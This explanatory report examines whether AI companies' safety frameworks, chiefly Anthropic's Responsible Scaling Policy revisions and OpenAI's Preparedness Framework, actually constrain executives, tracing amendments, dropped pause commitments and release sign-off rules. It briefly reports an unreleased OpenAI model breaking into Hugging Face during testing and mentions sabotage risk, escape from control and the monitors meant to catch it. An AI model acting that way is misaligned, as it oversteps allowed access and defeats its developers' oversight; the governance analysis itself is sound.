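# Whether AI company safety documents bind leadership or only voice safety teams

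## What AI company safety documents are and what binding would mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they will handle severe risks from those models, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The companies write these documents themselves, and several did so before any law required it. They also need revenue and race their rivals to release models, so people who follow the industry disagree about how much the documents count when a safety rule conflicts with a launch date.

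### The kinds of document

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities in its most advanced ("frontier") models to required safeguards. A model triggers the safeguards when it reaches a *capability threshold*, a specified level of dangerous ability. For example, Meta's Frontier AI Framework lists threat scenarios, such as small groups of low or moderate skill succeeding at complex chemical and biological work, and Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" them. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, excerpted the framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

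A *safety strategy paper* sets out how a company's researchers propose to make advanced AI safe, but does not set rules for releasing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, describes lines of work against misuse and against misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company keeps its thresholds in a separate framework.

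Companies also publish a report with each major model, usually called a *system card*, that gives test results and the company's conclusions. These reports let outsiders see how a company applies its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work.

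A newer type of safety document is written for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond the legal minimum, "remains the foundation". Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. The text a regulator can enforce may therefore leave out a company's most ambitious promises.

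### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea, which it had been discussing with several parties, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR said a developer should name the test results that would make further scaling unsafe and the protections it needs before reaching them. The developer should test often enough to catch the warning signs, be ready to pause if the protections are not ready in time, let outsiders check that it does all this, and avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way. METR wrote that adopting such a policy should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of whether a developer would recognise danger and react. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them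 as a substitute for regulation. In December OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document".

Governments then turned a practice of a few companies into an industry promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the United Kingdom and South Korea announced together. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The thresholds had to be specific enough to assess whether a model had breached them. If mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and the signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve"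 if they publicly explained why.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on evidence up to June 2026, still found no framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and told Mistral to publish a full one. It also found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which never signed.

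### Who could bind whom

Safety teams run the tests, assess the safeguards and usually know most about a model's dangers. The chief executive runs the company and answers for its products and finances. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive for a few days in November 2023. Investors supply the money for computing power and staff, and can withhold it. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and have powers over its board. Regulators can act only where there is a law to enforce.

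*Formal authority* is the decision-making power that the document assigns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives company leadership the final decision, after a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most leave unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

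A document is *binding in effect* if it changed a decision leaders would otherwise have made, or if someone else could enforce it against them. This does not always match formal authority. A safety group with only an advisory role may win every argument because leaders do not want to overrule it on the record, while a board with clear power to stop a release may never use it.

### Two readings

On one reading, the documents constrain leaders. A company that publishes a threshold has told its staff, customers and critics what it will do once a model crosses it, and a chief executive who goes back on that loses credibility with all of them. Anthropic encouraged this reading. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in the idea, it called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In October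 2023, one of its researchers argued in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a halt to AI development lacked a coherent policy and that good frameworks were a concrete one. Companies still invoke the documents when discussing current decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a forthcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is the level at which its framework calls for safeguards during development, even before release is considered.

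On the other reading, the documents record what safety staff want, while leaders still make every decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is not neutral. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that it has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. But Anthropic admits in its current policy that it "cannot commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so the finding about that company does not depend on the panel's views.

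An insider's account supports parts of both readings. The Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and who had worked with METR on the original idea, explained the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee does not believe that any frontier company will pause or significantly slow its development because of such a policy. This is strong evidence because it is a damaging admission from someone who helped design the frameworks. But the employee also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been.

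Blocking dangerous requests meant building filters into the production systems and keeping them cheap to run. It also meant dealing with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, ruling on exemptions, and getting partner companies to run the same filters. Most of the people whose help this took had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They could see from the policy that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it, so obstructing it meant friction and perhaps escalation. The employee calls this a "forcing function". The pressure fell mainly on people below the leadership, who had the leaders' wishes in writing. When leaders use a safety document to move their own organisation, it is not quite binding them, nor is it only voicing the safety team's views. Such a case is little evidence of what happens when the leaders themselves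 want something else.

### Four tests

Four questions separate a document that binds leaders from one that advises them.

1. Does the text state a rule in advance?
2. Can someone other than the person bound enforce it?
3. Can that person rewrite it cheaply?
4. Has it ever changed a costly decision?

A rule set in advance needs a condition that others can check and a consequence that follows from it. Companies often supply only one of these. xAI's framework relies on numerical benchmarks more than most, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach to a deployment decision. Other frameworks state a clear consequence but leave the condition vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because the companies wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure it.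 Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" appear in passages about the most expensive step, pausing development. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse.

Enforcement has to come from someone the chief executive cannot simply overrule, such as a board, a body of trustees, a court or a regulator. Public embarrassment may change what leaders do, but nobody can invoke it to stop a release. Enforcement inside companies is weak, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

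A rule hardly binds a leader who can amend it on the eve of a release. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Frequent revision does not prove bad faith, since some of the changes corrected wording and one gave the trustees more power. How firmly a rule binds depends on who must agree to a change, whether the company has to explain it, and whether the company can loosen the rule without amending it. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the change.

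The most direct evidence that a document binds leadership is that it led the company to give up something valuable, but this is also the hardest evidence to get. A delay may have had some other cause, and a threshold that no model has crossed has not yet required the company to give anything up. Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Anthropic employee describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the next level of dangerous capability, because the old policy would then have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The employee does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Still, if the measurement leaves room for judgment, a company can avoid a strict rule and appear never to have triggered it.

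### Binding, quality and sincerity

A document may pass all four tests and still be a poor plan. The employee's main argument for loosening Anthropic's policy is that firm early commitments can commit a company to the wrong priorities. The old policy pushed security work towards preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the employee worries that this came at the expense of unglamorous improvements against many other threats. Later requirements seemed to demand protection from state-backed attackers within about two years, which the employee thought impossible without halting development, perhaps for years. METR had foreseen a related problem in 2023, that careful developers might slow down while careless ones pressed on. It proposed letting a developer continue in some scenarios after exhausting other options, provided it told its employees, its board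 and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously disagrees. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, though other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The case for flexibility is reasonable, but outsiders have trouble checking it, because a company will publish much the same explanation whether it dropped a rule because the rule was badly designed or because it was about to constrain the company.

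Safety staff can believe every line of a framework, and be right about the danger, without having the power to hold back a model. This is why the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence before a release.

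## Who writes the documents and who can rewrite them

Safety staff do much of the drafting, but a draft becomes company policy only when someone with authority over the company adopts it. Whoever adopts a policy can usually change it too, so the value of a strict rule depends partly on how hard it is to replace.

### Drafting and adopting

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) lists about thirty researchers as authors, as scientific papers do, and sets out the research they think the problem needs. Executives could decline to fund that research without breaking a promise or having to announce the decision. One of the researchers, Shane Legg, co-founded the company, which may make the paper more persuasive internally but doesn't oblige the company to follow it.

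OpenAI issues its framework in the company's name. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, but leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decides, as it does on releases. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision afterwards, but leadership does not have to ask the board before changing the text. When OpenAI adopted this version in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further study, and recorded the changes in a log at the back.

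Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees have other powers over the board, but they only advise on amendments. A chief executive who wants a looser rule therefore has to persuade the directors first, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can act and risk a reversal later. Anthropic must log what changed and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give advance notice. The log covers only changes that went through, so outsiders would not know if the board ever rejected one.

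Not every sentence in a board-approved policy is a promise. In its current policy, Anthropic separates commitments it will keep regardless of what its rivals do from public goals and recommendations for the whole industry. Those commitments include keeping its filters and access controls against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. The goals, which Anthropic keeps in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments".

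The recommendations are the most demanding part. For example, once AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says such a developer would probably also need controls to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on internal use. This explicit restraint on a chief executive is among the measures Anthropic does not promise to adopt unilaterally.

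### How the pause commitment came and went

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outruns the company's safety procedures.

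Anthropic's commitment had an exception from the start, and GovAI traced how it grew. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception a good deal. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. From then on the whole commitment was conditional, though the condition appeared only in a footnote.

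Anthropic also used version 2.0 to relax or qualify requirements it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin the old policy required, and it noted in the new policy that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. The lapses were small, Anthropic disclosed them itself, and both changes had sensible reasons.

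Some amendments added commitments instead of loosening the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. The ASL-3 Security Standard set out how well Anthropic had to protect a model's weights from theft. The company had already excluded the "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider" from the thieves it had to be able to stop. In version 2.2 it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone or an ordinary employee working for a foreign government. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard.

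Anthropic called the revision minor. The company may have found that it could not meet the old wording in time for the launch, or the people implementing the standard may have realised only then that the footnote covered attackers no company at that level could realistically stop. The timing fits both explanations. Because the rule on insiders had changed the week before, no leader had to choose between delaying Claude Opus 4 and launching it in breach of that rule.

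Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the ladder with a division between company plans and industry-wide recommendations. GovAI found that it dropped the earlier versions' description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also moved its toughest future security standard, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, into the recommendations, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

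One of the thresholds Anthropic removed had been close to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic judged, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. Two weeks after publishing that judgment, it replaced the threshold with a far higher one: AI that could compress two years of progress in the field into one. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but no longer requires an affirmative case.

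The pause commitment has not returned in any of the four versions since. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, but a company has that freedom without a policy, and the clarification does not require it to pause. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover.

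Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists further changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress could run at twice the rate expected without AI's help, with automation a plausible main cause.

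### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' answers

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the rewrite. He described pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and GovAI points out that this pressure could also mislead the public about the risk. The company can be candid more easily once a finding of danger no longer triggers a pause or a costly upgrade. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

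GovAI worries that if Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptable but releases it anyway, the report will not get the reaction a pause would have. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. The rewrite may well produce more honest measurements, but they will have much less effect.

The argument against pausing alone starts from the premise that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one careful company stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company loses access to the most advanced models, so it can no longer do useful safety research or influence anyone. On this view, its pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough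 to prepare for.

This argument assumes that rivals would not slow down in response, that they are appreciably less careful, and that the company that stays in the race will use its position well. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics challenged the first assumption. One argued that the leaders of AI companies help to create or destroy the political will to slow AI down. If competition was forcing Anthropic to give up things that matter for human survival, the commenter wrote, it should be saying so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky answered that political will had fallen well short of what he had hoped for, and that asking for too much has downsides of its own. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real but thinks Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation if, by its own logic, only regulation can solve the problem.

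Critics can also point to companies imitating each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits, he writes, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. The effect is stronger for a leading company, which is a reason not to fall behind. If good practices spread this way, retreats can too, which is why GovAI worries about the rewrite's effect on other companies.

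In November 2026 Anthropic partly slowed down on its own, pausing general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The delay was to last six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first and that AI can be built safely. He adds that he would stop if he came to believe it could not be.

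His two positions are compatible. A company that holds back a release can go on training and using its models internally, so it gives up revenue but keeps much of its technical position. The episode weakens the broader claim that competition leaves a careful company no room to wait. It is weaker evidence that the policy binds leadership, since Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and chose both the delay and the conditions for ending it.

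Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. One commenter recalled being told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and being invited to hold Anthropic to it. The commenter argued that a promise to pause under certain conditions means nothing if the company can change it at any time: "That's not how commitments work." In this view, the decision had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Another critic had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the link between danger and pausing.

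Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change almost beyond recognition, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also pointed to his earlier writing on such commitments, which discussed escape clauses for when a less careful rival was about to pull ahead. The policy's text supports the critics for the first year, when only an extreme emergency would have released the company, and supports Karnofsky after October 2024, when it included the broad exception. That does not excuse employees who described a conditional promise as a firm one. GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them.

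One commenter complained that nobody was mentioning Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and the commenter expected him to become very rich when the company went public. That is a reason to be warier of his arguments for the change than of his admissions, which don't help the company. Karnofsky is also a prominent advocate of safety policies, yet he wrote the version with fewer hard commitments and argued for it in public, which complicates the idea that these documents record what safety staff want while executives hold them back.

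### Clauses tied to what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 option to adjust its requirements after a rival's poorly guarded release has more conditions than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's system is at its "High" or "Critical" level and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own requirements in that area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. The reasoning is based on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

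The conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met most of them. "More protective than the other developer" is also a weak standard, because it falls as the least careful developer becomes more careless. A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the clause. When the SAG assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and the safeguards on those models. This is an ordinary part of each review and doesn't trigger the duty to announce a lowered requirement. A safeguard that would have looked inadequate a year earlier may pass because the baseline risk has risen.

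Anthropic's current clauses work in the opposite direction. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from a lower level and promises to do more in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost would be comparable.

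The promise to delay is the closest the current policy comes to the old pause commitment, but it is narrow. With several companies releasing models of similar ability, clear evidence of a long lead will be rare. Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead and therefore has to slow down, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic can require extra approval for the argument that is easiest to abuse, a comparison with competitors' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Report on their own, but if such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report.

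### OpenAI reopens its framework

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it too would rewrite its rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought its framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had shown the risks were growing. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Its forthcoming model Astra had also shown signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks, which led the company to pause some work.

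OpenAI had anticipated this rewrite in its 2025 framework, writing that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. But on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, the company stated in *Path to Astra* that Astra already met the Critical threshold under the existing framework.

For Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's existing framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No company has published a stricter consequence, but OpenAI decides what the standard is and can end the halt by writing it, without amending the framework. That may be the right design while nobody knows what adequate safeguards look like, but it makes the quality of the unwritten standard more important than the requirement to halt.

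OpenAI's managers adopted an expensive precaution after an accident, without waiting for a new written framework. Constantin describes monitoring that checks every token, the small chunks of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI applied it to all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August, eleven days before the announcement, and made it compulsory for a major stage of training on its most capable models. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated the model.

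### What a public amendment costs

The critics argue that if the person bound by a rule can rewrite it, the rule is only a statement of current intentions. The usual reply is that a company faces consequences for rewriting a rule in public. It has to explain the change, journalists compare the old text with the new, and staff and allies who defended the old promise feel let down.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a company can lose trust by rewriting its commitments. Even a computer games magazine reported the end of its pause commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. A commenter on Karnofsky's post told a long-standing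 critic of such policies that the critic's view had held up better than the commenter's own. Anthropic will find it harder to get people to rely on its next promise.

The company made the change anyway. Reputational damage deters a company from weakening a rule only if it would be worse than keeping the rule. The threat of it may be enough to protect a rule requiring a few weeks of extra testing. But the pause commitment was meant for a moment when compliance might make the company lose its place in the industry, and Karnofsky says the old requirements could have meant halting for years. Bad press is a weak deterrent by comparison. Concern about its reputation may still have influenced what the company did next, since GovAI describes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as compensation for the lost commitment.

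Changing a safety document is also easier when fewer people notice. Few readers can say what a "sophisticated insider" is, and the May 2025 footnote took one sentence to change, while dropping a promise to pause is easy to put in a headline. Companies can therefore easily loosen the technical definitions that determine whether the promise to pause ever applies.

Anthropic now openly relies on reputation. It wrote the Roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself on, and it says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals it has completed or substantially changed. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January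 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. This is good evidence that the company does the work it sets itself. But Anthropic chose goals it thought achievable and judged the result itself, so the archive cannot yet show what happens when a goal gets in the way of a product.

Neither company promises notice before a looser rule takes effect. Anthropic changed the insider footnote eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. If it had been required to publish amendments three months before relying on them, it would have had to delay the model or admit a breach.

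## How a release decision is signed off

In most launches, the company applies its safety rules without amending them. It does this through *sign-off*, the internal steps for approving a model for training, internal use or release. These steps determine who must read the safety team's evidence and who can launch the model despite it.

### OpenAI's reports and reviewers

OpenAI has been working on a new Preparedness Framework since August 2026, but its published release procedure is still the one in version 2, from April 2025. The procedure covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do, and big changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them or publishing their weights. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the procedure applies in unclear cases. It also approves the threat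 models, which are accounts of how a dangerous ability could lead to mass harm. It can only make recommendations about the launch itself.

OpenAI's staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous ability. Staff then submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with the results and anything that affects how to interpret them.

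If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores stayed below the warning levels, it may find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists, before deciding.

A high score alone is not decisive, because the SAG makes a holistic judgment that also considers how reliable the tests were. This allows the SAG to be cautious, but also to explain bad results away. As an example of caution, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for regulators, reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

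On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. The conclusion followed a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI did not say whether its Safety Advisory Group or its chief executive had made the finding.

Once a model crosses the "High" threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (The document for regulators uses a lower bar, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.) They match each danger to specific protections, give evidence that they work, and note the gaps in that evidence. They also assess the *residual risk*, the risk left once the safeguards are in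 place.

Staff can argue that misuse is under control because the model resists jailbreaks, because monitors would catch abusers in time, or because only trustworthy customers will have access. They can argue that the model won't cause harm on its own because it cannot autonomously carry out the tasks this would require, or because human and AI overseers would stop it. OpenAI expects that most launches may need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier models.

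The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still dealing with the danger, so if the SAG wants a long delay, it has to explain why nothing smaller would work.

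OpenAI does not say how confident the SAG must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's first reaction to version 2, calls it clearly better than the old one but says the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two reviewers could agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether the model was ready, so the outcome depends more on who makes the final decision than it would under a more precise standard.

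### Who has the last word at OpenAI

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes "all final decisions", including whether to launch and whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework.

Members of OpenAI's SAG serve one-year terms. Leadership can reappoint them for continuity or replace them for a fresh view. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and leadership expects to rotate that post. The short terms give members little protection, because a chief executive who finds a member obstructive can let the term run out instead of dismissing them.

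The people who prepare the evidence may not be independent of the people building the models either. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the commentary newsletter AI Datum Point, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. The merger may help safety staff learn about new models earlier, but it also sends disputes between the two sides to an executive whose main job is research.

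Under the "filibuster" clause, leadership can decide without the SAG taking part. One purpose might be to stop a committee from blocking a launch by delaying its review indefinitely. But OpenAI does not limit the clause to delays or emergencies, so a chief executive could also use it to skip a review that was likely to go badly. OpenAI already has a fast-track procedure for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the SAG stays involved but works faster.

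OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A chief executive who thought the safeguards inadequate and launched anyway would break this rule. But leadership can reject the SAG's finding and decide for itself that the safeguards are good enough, so the rule obliges a chief executive who wants to launch to take the position that the risk is acceptable. That has some value, because OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning, and a leader who disagrees does so against a written record.

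OpenAI's document for regulators does not change who decides on a release. In it, the company says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk, and that it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For deployment governance, the document refers readers back to Appendix B. It adds one body, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

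The last step is review by the board, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can examine decisions and demand reports. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes safety and security decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control after OpenAI's restructuring. The board can reverse a launch, but leadership can launch without its approval, and OpenAI sets no waiting period between the decision and the launch.

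The board may not hear of a dispute in time. When OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it said the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Version 2 has no such arrangement. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes" and can require information from leadership, whose decisions it is checking.

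### Anthropic's second signature

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's, but at Anthropic the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the officer approved training and release decisions and checked that major contracts were consistent with the policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches to the officer, who had to promptly tell the board about any that posed a material risk of catastrophe.

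Anthropic has given the post to two of its co-founders. By October 2024, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, had taken it over from Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is harder to push aside than a mid-level manager, but also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer is partly judging his own work.

In that period, the chief executive and the officer made the final decision on a report about the model's capabilities. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees had no vote on the release.

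Under the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports, each of which covers its models together. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

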